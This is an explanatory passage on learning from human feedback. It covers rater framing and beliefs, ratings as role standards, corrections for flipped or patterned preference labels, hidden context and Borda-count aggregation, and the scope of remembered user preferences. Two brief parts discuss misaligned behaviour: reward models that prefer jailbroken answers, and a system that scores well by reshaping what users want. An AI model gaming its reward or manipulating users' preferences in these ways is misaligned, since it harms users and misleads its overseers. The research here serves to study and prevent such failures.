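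- **Training raters.** Groups of ten learned to calculate one of the two quantities. Both groups shifted significantly in the game they had trained on. When they moved to a new game, only the group trained on partial return differed significantly from untrained people, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring and people already leaned towards it.
- **Changing the question.** Groups of nine saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" Only the wording about outcomes produced a significant shift, and it was small.

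Raters who follow the algorithm's assumption more closely don't always produce better training data. In the original game, people trained on partial return did follow it, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed poorly. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of identifying a reward function from partial returns. In a version of the game with random tunnels, they reworded the question to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would consider the expected outcome, but this significantly shifted people towards judging decisions instead.

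Except in the test with displayed numbers, the groups were very small. Participants had also learned the game's scoring before they rated anything, so the experiments show how people turn a known goal into choices, not whether they have goals of their own. Still, adapting the feedback model to what people naturally do seems more sensible than training every rater to calculate something else.

### What raters think the AI can do

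Judging a decision also requires guessing what will happen next. For example, a short road along a cliff is better than a detour for an excellent driver but not for a poor one. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters take this into account.

The researchers showed some participants a video of a self-driving car that drove well, and others one of a car that drifted across lanes and crashed. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who saw the crash favoured caution more than people who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers kept only 138 of the 259 people they had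 recruited and analysed only answers that participants were extremely confident about, so the size of the effect among ordinary raters is uncertain.

Simulations suggest that raters' wrong beliefs about an agent can make it perform worse. Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with a cliff, using choices from simulated raters who assumed that it made random moves at a certain rate. An agent that never moved at random scored an average of 7.92 when raters knew this and 3.47 when they thought half its moves were random. An agent that made half its moves at random scored −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who assumed it made none, because it learned from the latter to walk too close to the cliff. However, an agent with 10% random moves did better with raters who assumed it made none than with raters who knew the true rate.

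Raters' beliefs should be about the agent after training, since that is when it will act on their ratings. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads raters to make the choices that produce the best agent after training. Nobody can know in advance which belief that is, so they recommend telling raters about the agent's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour during training.

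The same problem could arise with the email assistant. A rater who thinks the assistant can negotiate may prefer a draft that invites the client to discuss prices, while one who doubts this may prefer a draft that refers the client to a colleague, even though both could want the same outcome for the user. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who knew their answers would train a system overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

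### Ratings as judgments about a role

A rating that depends on the question and on what the rater thinks the AI is for may not report a personal preference at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defends this view, pointing out that raters usually judge how well an answer follows instructions, or how harmless or truthful it is. These ratings judge whether something is good of its kind, and a person can make that judgment without wanting the thing, as when a vegetarian recognizes a good steak knife.

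On this account, a model learns the standards of its role from ratings. A general assistant should aim for the ideal of a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate what that involves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant admits when it is uncertain what a person wants, leaves hard choices to them, respects the values behind their requests, and takes account of other people. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences as part of doing its job well.

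This changes what developers should do with the inconsistent ratings. People can see that "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is a competent reply to "Hello" without having a preference about greetings. A score of 10 is then a mistake, which developers can correct instead of discarding the item. The reply about Kanye West is harder, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a good assistant should give its opinion of a public figure. But that disagreement is about a policy, so developers could settle it by setting out the arguments and agreeing on a rule, though not by averaging 87 and 54. The harm ratings in PluriHarms already fit this view, since nobody asked those raters what they preferred.

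Preferences can also give the wrong answer even when people express them perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most saying yes. Those answers may be accurate evidence of what users enjoy, but they don't settle whether the model should write the stories. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that even coherent, widely shared preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the worry that interacting with an AI helps form people's preferences. A system could then score well by changing what people want, and measuring how well it satisfies their preferences wouldn't reveal that it had done so.

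The field has mostly not made these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), RLHF treats a deep moral commitment the same way as a superficial taste.

### The case for keeping preferences

The theoretical argument for preferences as the target comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that the AI's do too, and that everyone has the same beliefs about the world. Suppose also that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the AI must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

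U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is the utility of outcome x to person i, and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. The last condition is hard to reject, since an AI that violated it would sometimes choose an outcome that everyone thought was worse. But the theorem concerns coherent preferences over outcomes, so it gives little support to training on ratings of answers, especially from people who change their minds within three days.

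The practical case for treating ratings as preferences is stronger, because many questions have no right answer. Lambert's lecture in the RLHF Book gives the examples of which poem is better and which tone is kinder, and notes that developers turn to preferences for such questions. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function from preferences can work well in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost.

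Preferences also limit the power of whoever writes the standards. If a user says an email is too long, a developer's rule about email length shouldn't override that. Role standards would presumably leave such matters to the user, but in practice the company that trains the model would likely decide which matters those are. A standard also doesn't make raters reliable, since the person who scored two versions of the same reactor request at 100 and 0 was already judging against one.

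The better target therefore depends on who bears the consequences. A user's preference should nearly always decide the tone of their own email, even if they formed it a moment ago. When the email would mislead a client, the user's preference is only one consideration, and whether a paid rater likes the draft hardly matters. In that case, developers should ask raters whether a good assistant would have written the email.

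## Handling wrong labels

A rater who firmly prefers the shorter of two emails may still be recorded as preferring the longer one, perhaps because they misread a draft or clicked the wrong button. If such errors are random, developers can largely correct for them without knowing which labels are wrong, but errors that follow a pattern are much harder to correct for.

### Random flips

In the simplest model, every label has the same probability of being backwards, called the flip rate (ε). If p is the share of people who truly prefer answer A, then:

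share of records favouring A = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, but 20% of labels are flipped. The share of labels favoring A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. *ROPO* (2024) proves that ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) learns this 74% instead of the true 90%. The model still ranks A above B, but it underestimates how strongly people prefer A, because the reward gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.0.

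A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse the calculation:

p = (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9

The result is 90% and not 100%, so the correction keeps the tenth of people who really do prefer B.

Random label flips are equally likely in easy and hard comparisons, whereas the mistakes that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for are rare when the reward gap is large.

### Building the correction into training

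Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this correction to the penalty that DPO minimizes:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded choice − ε × penalty for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier email example, the penalty was 0.31 for a record favouring the short email and 1.31 for one favouring the long email. With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected penalties are −0.02 and 1.65. If a rater truly chose the short email, the record is right 80% of the time and backwards 20%, so the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 ≈ 0.31, which matches the original penalty for a correct label.

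An older method, conservative DPO, adds the two penalties instead of subtracting one from the other. This keeps the model from becoming overconfident in any single label, but it moves the estimate further from the true preference rate. In the 90% example, the model learns 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 ≈ 64%.

The correction removes the bias but needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues analyzed a simple class of models and found that the amount grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as much data at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as much at 40%. They also trained a small model to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. The average reward was 0.99 with the corrected method, the same as with clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO.

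### Guessing the flip rate wrongly

The records alone may not reveal the flip rate. If 74% of them favour A, perhaps 90% of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels are flipped, or perhaps 74% prefer A and every label is right. The estimate therefore depends on what the developer assumes:

| Assumed flip rate | Estimated share who prefer A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% (correct) | 90% |
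| 25% | 98% |
| 30% | 110% |

The last estimate is impossible. In training, the corrected penalty would keep falling as the reward gap widened, so the formula would not stop the model from becoming ever more certain. Any assumed rate below 50% leaves the ranking of A and B unchanged, so a wrong guess mainly distorts how strong the preference looks. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which makes a similar correction in reinforcement learning, finds that a wrong estimate rescales the update and adds some bias.

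Correcting for flipped labels can substantially increase error when no labels are flipped. In simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), the corrected method had a relative error of 0.445 on clean labels, compared with 0.162 for ordinary DPO. When labels were randomly flipped at rates of 10% to 40%, the corrected method had a lower average error, 0.406 compared with 0.632.

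Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the assumed flip rate, the share of preference labels that are reversed, by testing several values on held-out data. They tried values from 10% to 40% on a public Anthropic dataset whose true flip rate is unknown, and 10% worked best. Errors on attention checks could also give a rough estimate, though raters' care can vary with the content.

### How much noise hurts

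*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), an early controlled study, used models with 770 million parameters, which are tiny by today's standards. A larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences, and the researchers then corrupted a share of them. Up to 30% wrong labels, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong.

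Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label error: random flips, errors concentrated on close comparisons, and errors caused by random noise in the scores behind each choice. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm. Removing close comparisons helped with the last two but not with random flips, which are just as common among clear comparisons. However, the filter used the same reward model that determined the correct labels, so developers should expect smaller gains in practice.

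Later work confirms that noise is harmful but gives a mixed picture of the remedies. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons. These are its win rates against ordinary DPO trained without added flips, as judged by a reward model:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Corrected DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
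| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

The conservative and corrected methods both received the true flip rate, but the correction recovered only part of the loss. RW-DPO, the researchers' own method, instead gives each comparison a weight. At a weight of 1, the method uses the label as given. At 0.5 the label has no influence, and at 0 the method reverses the label. The weight falls when the model's prediction strongly conflicts with the label.

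It is unclear why RW-DPO did so well. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO, a rival method, did equally well on average, although its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than random corrections would have. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers flipped no labels. The high win rates are therefore weak evidence that either method works by finding wrong labels.

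Noise can also build up when developers train in several rounds. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the win rate of ordinary DPO rose from 58.2 to 63.9 over successive rounds with no added noise. At a noise level of 70%, it fell from 49.2 after the first round to 42.8 after the third. But that level is extreme, and if it means that 70% of labels were backwards, more training on them should make the model worse.

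### Checking human labels with a committee of models

These experiments add errors to a dataset, but developers also need to know how many errors it already contains. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the human labels in Anthropic's dataset with the rankings of eight reward models. The human label matched none of the eight models in 7.1% of comparisons, and only one to three of them in another 18.7%. In one case, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the response labeled as better suggested asking the dog.

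Three people then relabelled 160 of the comparisons and explained their choices. From these, the researchers identified six sources of unreliability:

- The original rater made a plain mistake.
- The question was a matter of taste, such as where to travel.
- Raters valued different things in an answer.
- Raters saw the same faults but disagreed about how serious they were.
- Both answers were harmful.
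- Both answers were false or irrelevant.

Only the first is clearly a wrong label. Plain mistakes made up 64% of the cases the researchers examined from the group where no reward model agreed with the original label. But they examined only cases where most of the new annotators also rejected that label, so the share of mistakes in the whole group could be lower.

The reward models had learned from preference data, so their disagreement with a rater doesn't prove the rater was wrong. If that data favoured confident answers, all eight models might score a confident answer higher even when the rater correctly preferred a cautious one. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not match true human preferences. Still, the new annotators agreed with the original label more often when more of the models did, so the committee is probably useful for choosing which labels to check.

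Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same dataset and found that their average score contradicted about a quarter of the labels. A reward model trained only on the lowest-scoring fifth of the data did worse than chance on held-out comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the labels in the lowest-scoring group the researchers checked and 96% in the highest. This suggests that many of the low-scoring labels were mistakes, but raters with consistently unusual tastes could also produce a reward model that does worse than chance on everyone else's choices.

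### Why more data doesn't fix a pattern

Suppose 60% of people prefer a short email to a long one, but in 30% of cases the rater is in a hurry and picks the long email regardless of preference. The short email is then chosen in only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the records. The measured share might be several points away from 42% with 100 records, but with a million it will be almost exactly 42%, and the model will confidently learn the wrong ranking. If 30% of the labels had flipped at random instead, the short email would have been chosen in 54% of the records and still ranked first.

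Correcting for random flips makes this worse. The hurried raters reversed 18% of all labels, and entering that rate in the formula gives (0.42 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.36) ≈ 38%, which is further from 60% than the uncorrected 42%. Users who complain about every refusal, justified or not, also push the data in one direction.

Luo and colleagues found a similar limit in their simulations. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, ordinary DPO learned preferences whose direction was off by about 0.59 radians (34 degrees), and the correction for random flips didn't reduce this error. RW-DPO reduced it only to 0.57, while training on the correct labels gave an error of 0.15. A method that uses its first fit to identify bad labels has trouble when those labels have already distorted the fit.

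Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each comparison, meaning the probability that its label is reversed. They base the estimate on the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the model, and the rewards the model assigns. A comparison with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no influence on training, and above 50% the model is trained on the reversed label. This suits raters who make more mistakes on long, difficult answers. But the estimate uses only the size of the difference in length between the two answers, not which one is longer, so it can't directly represent raters who favour long answers.

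### Errors that depend on what the rater sees

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested patterned errors on simulated robots. They flipped labels on particular kinds of comparison, such as those between similar movements or those where the reward model was unsure. Then they trained robots with RIME, a method designed to filter out wrong labels. These are the average rewards for one running robot:

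| Labels flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped where the reward model was unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 550 |
| 20% | 555 | 455 |
| 30% | 473 | 182 |
| 40% | 309 | 2 |

RIME looks for labels that contradict the reward model's prediction, so it can miss wrong labels when the model has no firm prediction. In tests on three robots and eight kinds of patterned error, RIME did worse with patterned errors than with random flips in 83% of cases at the 10% noise level. The differences were often small compared with the variation between runs, and RIME handled some patterns better than random flips. For example, a walking robot did better when the errors fell on movements with large forces, perhaps because RIME could detect those errors.

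Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no special protection against noise. RIME came first in 6% of cases for the running robot, 37% for the walking robot and 44% for a four-legged one. A method chosen at random from the four would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did clearly worse than that only on the running robot. Even so, developers can't assume that a method built for random noise will beat an ordinary one on patterned errors.

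Language models that label data also make errors that follow a pattern. The researchers asked three vision-language models to compare images of a cart balancing a pole, and the models' mistakes clustered on images that looked alike. The smallest model got 45.8% of the labels wrong, but a controller trained on its labels scored −201. A controller trained on labels with the same share flipped at random scored −2,237. Mistaking one nearly upright pole for another does little harm. For the two larger models, whose labels were more accurate, random flips gave slightly better scores than the models' own errors, but the researchers ran those tests only once. In a harder football task, the models got 30–46% of the labels wrong and no robot learned to score.

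The harm from labeling errors depends on which comparisons are mislabeled. Errors between nearly equal answers may do little harm, but errors that consistently favor longer answers train the model to write long answers.

### Discarding, down-weighting, relabelling or asking again

Developers who suspect particular labels have four main options:

| Remedy | What it assumes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
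| Discard the label | Suspect labels are mostly wrong or uninformative | Losing valid but unusual preferences |
| Give it less weight | The model can roughly tell which labels are doubtful | Weakening those preferences |
| Reverse it | The checker is right more often than the rater on these comparisons | Recording the opposite of what someone wants |
| Ask again | New answers won't repeat the old mistake | Higher cost, and biases that raters share |

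Yeh and colleagues combined several of these approaches. They reversed labels that all eight reward models rejected, removed the harmlessness comparisons where only one to three models agreed with the label, and kept everything else. With GPT-4o as judge, a model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons with one trained on the original data. However, 18% of the reversed labels they had examined reflected matters of taste or differing standards, so the cleaning probably reversed some valid preferences.

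Wang and colleagues make a softer change by replacing each label with a probability based on the reward models' average score. In one comparison, the response labeled better was "That's a tough one," in reply to a question about studying for a test. It scored 5.86 lower than the detailed answer labeled worse, so the method gives it about a 0.3% probability of being better, almost completely reversing the label. When the two scores are nearly equal, the probability is near 50%.

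Any checker can learn only so much from one label. Luo and colleagues prove that, if a label is equally likely to be correct or flipped, even someone who knows the true rewards will misclassify it with probability 1/(1 + exp(reward gap)). That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Collecting more labels for the same comparison can help. If three raters each err independently 20% of the time, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. But if all three favour long answers, they will probably agree on the wrong one, and it would be better to show them answers of equal length.

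Extra answers are expensive, so Yeh and colleagues suggest asking raters to recheck labels that every reward model rejects, and hiring more raters for comparisons on which the models disagree. People still decide the labels, and the committee of models only helps select which comparisons they review.

Discarding labels is most dangerous when the disagreement is legitimate. Some of Yeh and colleagues' annotators preferred an assistant that answers directly, while others preferred one that asks a follow-up question first. Suppose these groups make up 70% and 30% of users, and every label is correct. If a committee that favors direct answers discards the labels it disagrees with, all the remaining labels will favor direct answers. Correcting for random flips would also shrink the minority, from 30% to 17%, if the developer wrongly assumed that 20% of labels were flipped. Yeh and colleagues chose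 to keep most such comparisons. Asking the same rater again would help, since a rater is more likely to repeat a real preference than a misclick.

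## Deciding how widely a remark applies

A user who says "Make it formal" may mean this email, every email they send at work, or everything they write. A developer could even conclude that all users want formal emails. The words don't specify the remark's scope, meaning the situations and people it should apply to. If the AI system interprets the scope too narrowly, the user has to repeat the remark, but if it interprets the scope too widely, it changes emails that nobody complained about. Infants face a similar choice when they see an adult react to an object and have to guess whether other people would react the same way.

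### Why one remark spreads

Suppose a developer stores the remark as a record in which the formal draft is preferred to the friendly one for the request "Write to the client". DPO then makes "Dear" more likely and "Hey" less likely after that request. The same network weights also produce emails to friends, so those become somewhat more formal too, and no record favors a friendly draft there. DPO penalizes large changes from the starting model, but only on the prompts in the training data.

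Putting the feedback in the model's prompt doesn't reliably stop the model from applying it too widely either. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested this with 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some situations, such as a rule that answers to Python coding questions should contain only code. They told a small model, Mistral-7B, to apply the feedback only where it was relevant. The model followed the feedback well, but it also changed many answers it should have left alone.

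### Training a model on where the feedback stops

Stephan and colleagues' own method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into a set of training examples. With "Make my work emails formal", it would go roughly like this:

1. GPT-4 lists kinds of request to which the feedback could apply, such as emails to suppliers, and writes many requests of each kind.
2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, which resemble those requests but should get the same answer as before. An email to the user's sister would be one.
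3. The researchers add unrelated requests from a public dataset, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
4. The model answers every request as it normally would. Where the feedback applies, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback.
5. The researchers train the model to prefer the revised answers where the feedback applies and to reproduce its original answers everywhere else.

The last step minimizes a sum of three penalties:

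total penalty = DPO penalty where the feedback applies + w₁ × penalty for change on unrelated requests + w₂ × penalty for change on near misses

The penalty for change is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model now gives to its original answer. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour.

The researchers compared each trained model with the original on new requests. In the table, a score of 1 in the middle column would mean the model followed the feedback much better than before. The last column gives the average size of the change on near misses and unrelated requests, where the ideal is 0.

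| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Plain DPO on the revised answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitating the revised answers, and the original ones elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

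Stephan and colleagues summarize the result as a 30% reduction in overgeneralization, but their averages fall by about 70%, from 0.50 with the feedback in the prompt to 0.15 with C3PO. C3PO lost some of the improvement where the feedback applied, but much less than the other methods that reduced overgeneralization. Plain DPO did badly on both measures, perhaps because unconstrained training damaged the model's answers in general.

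The protection can also be too strict. When the researchers made the model match the original's full probabilities for every word on the protected requests, it followed the feedback much less on the requests where it should have. They also trained one set of weight changes for each of two pieces of feedback and added the two sets together. Across ten such pairs, the combined model followed both pieces of feedback about as well as separate models did.

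GPT-4 has to set the boundary that C3PO enforces. This is fairly easy when the feedback states its scope, as the rule about Python questions does. "Make it formal" doesn't, so GPT-4 would have to guess whether the user meant work emails or all emails, and training would then build that guess into the model.

Later research has mostly used verbal feedback to improve performance on a task. *More Than a Score* (2026), for example, describes recent methods that combine written critiques with numerical rewards, so that a model learns from both its first answer and the version it refined after a critique. These methods don't address where the feedback should stop applying.

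The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which learns directly from a user's next message, makes it easier to reverse a learned preference. They simulated a user who wanted concise, casual answers for 250 interactions and then wanted the opposite, and the model soon switched. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones. But these tests measured how well the model followed a preference, not whether it avoided applying the preference where it wasn't relevant. Adding C3PO's near misses would help test this.

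### Votes that the data can't tell apart

A reward model trained on many people's choices also has a scope problem, because it applies the combined result to everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute this problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the question the rater was answering, whether the rater was in a hurry and, if developers pool everyone's choices, the rater's identity.

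Suppose 60% of people prefer email A to email B by 1 point, and 40% prefer B by 5 points. If everyone picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives A a reward log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. But B is better on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points. The comparisons would be the same if the minority preferred B by only 0.1 points, so collecting more of them can't reveal the mistake.

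Raters' mistakes would help here if they occurred at the rate that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Raters who prefer A by 1 point would pick it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B by 5 would almost always pick B, so A would win just 44% of comparisons. Developers can't count on this, because it requires people to make fewer mistakes when their preferences are stronger.

With only two answers, standard training amounts to a majority vote. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century Frenchman, Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. Suppose 60% of people rank a formal draft first, a neutral one second and a friendly one last, while the other 40% rank neutral first, friendly second and formal last:

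| Draft | Beats formal | Beats neutral | Beats friendly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Neutral | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Friendly | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The neutral draft gets the highest reward, even though most people prefer the formal one. If the developers had left out the friendly draft, formal would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes the related weakness that adding options similar to existing ones can change the winner. Raters could also gain by lying. If the people who like formal drafts claimed to prefer friendly to neutral, neutral's average would fall to 40% and formal would come first.

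The Borda count is sometimes a reasonable rule. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), it favours compromise answers that no group strongly objects to, and a neutral email may be a sensible default for strangers. It does more harm when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. The students who needed the information lose far more than the others gain.

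Ranking answers by average reward is a reasonable alternative, but the researchers prove that no method can recover that ranking in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. Methods can recover it when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, which isn't true of the grants. They also warn that an average gives great weight to people with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. Developers who want to know how much people care will have to ask them, or record who they are.

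### Predicting a range of rewards

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance. Another, the categorical version, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. In both, training adjusts the distributions so that a random draw from the chosen answer's distribution tends to be higher than one from the rejected answer's. A wide distribution suggests that people judged the answer in conflicting ways.

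The researchers tested this on the public Anthropic dataset, which others have used to study wrong labels. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, and the researchers withheld which question each rater had answered. They then measured how much of the variation in reward came from the answers themselves. With the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, a drop that revealed missing information without any label to indicate it.

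The same conflict helps to explain some jailbreaks. A harmful answer can be very helpful to the person who asked for it, so a reward model that blends the two standards may score it highly. The researchers collected pairs of safe and jailbroken answers and counted how often each reward model preferred the jailbroken one:

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
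|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, scored by its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored pessimistically | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pessimistic scoring rates each answer by the first percentile of its reward distribution, the value its reward has only a 1% chance of falling below. Suppose a jailbroken answer has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If both distributions are normal, their first percentiles are about −5.0 and −0.2, so the refusal scores higher.

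The gain comes from the pessimism, since the categorical model did worse than the standard one when scored by its average. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them. Pessimism suits questions of safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject an answer. It would be a poor rule for the tone of an email, because it would reject any style that a few people strongly dislike, even if the user asked for it.

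Other methods try to learn what the different groups want. *MiCRo* (2025) fits several reward functions at once and uses the prompt to set the weight of each. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) represents each person's reward function as a weighted mix of a few shared ones. If the shared functions rewarded formality and brevity, one user might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Estimating a new user's weights can then take very few comparisons.

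### Learning what one user wants

Jin and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from human interaction, uses a language model to summarize each user's past conversations into a short description, or persona. It then trains the assistant on preferences that hold for a given prompt and persona. A preference record can therefore show that a formal draft is better for a user who likes formality without implying that it is better for everyone.

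One version trains on answers rewritten after complaints. The other covers requests without a complaint. For these, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model given the persona picks the best and the worst. The personas also give a rough idea of which remarks apply to other people. Among 5,000 users in the WildChat collection, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual one. Users were much more divided on length, with 49.9% seeming to prefer expansive answers and 36.0% concise ones. On these figures, "Make it formal" is more likely than "Too long" to match what other users want.

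These are win rates against ChatGPT's original answers, from the AI judge that saw each user's earlier conversations:

| Model | Fits the user | Follows the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Trained with a reward model that had no persona | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Trained on rewrites | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Trained on rewrites, with the persona in the prompt | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |

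Most of the overall improvement also appeared without personas, so it probably reflects better answers in general. Adding the persona to the prompt made answers fit the user better but follow the request slightly less well. Ten people preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained model's 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but they were judging on behalf of other users, and the comparison doesn't separate personalization from general quality.

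AI judges may also overrate personalization. When the model had ordinary instructions, the 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the answer that used their personal information 38.7% of the time and the one written without it 41.9%. When the model was told to personalize whenever possible, they preferred the personalized answer 34.6% of the time and the other 49.3%. On comparisons where people had a clear preference, they chose the personalized answer 45.0% of the time, while an AI judge chose it 67.2% of the time. The researchers had selected pairs in which the personal information made a large difference, so typical answers would probably divide people less. Even so, Jin and colleagues' scores for how well answers fit the user could be too high.

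### When to use a remembered preference

Assistants that remember a user's preferences often apply them where they don't belong. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models stored preferences, such as a humorous tone or a nickname, then asked for formal messages to recipients such as banks and tax officials. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. One loan application addressed the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". Telling the models to use only suitable preferences cut these rates to 22% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Gemini, and hardly reduced Gemini's use of suitable ones. Letting a model reason before answering made it apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable.

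Newer models still have this problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user has the same preference and makes the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of the situations. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and got both answers right in only 4% to 18%. They did much better at choosing from four prepared replies, where most models got both situations right more than half the time.

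In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn from the prepared replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The benchmark counts this as a failure, though some coffee lovers would surely agree with the advice. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered both options, though offering both may sometimes be the best reply. The true failure rate is probably lower than the benchmark reports, but still too high to dismiss.

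An assistant needs to record the circumstances in which a preference held, such as "formal, in emails to clients", and compare them with the current ones. Retrieving only memories on the same topic won't work, because the coffee preference is on topic in both situations. A relevance filter let the preference through in both situations in 98.6% of pairs.

The scope of a remark also changes with time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) simulated four users over four months of work and personal life, with preferences such as when the assistant should ask before acting. About a third of these preferences differed between work and home, and each user changed five settings after something went wrong. Memory systems that searched past conversations did no better than having no memory. A system that kept notes in files made better choices but applied preferences outside their proper context.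 The users were modelled on television characters, so the proportions may not match real life.

### Moods and lasting preferences

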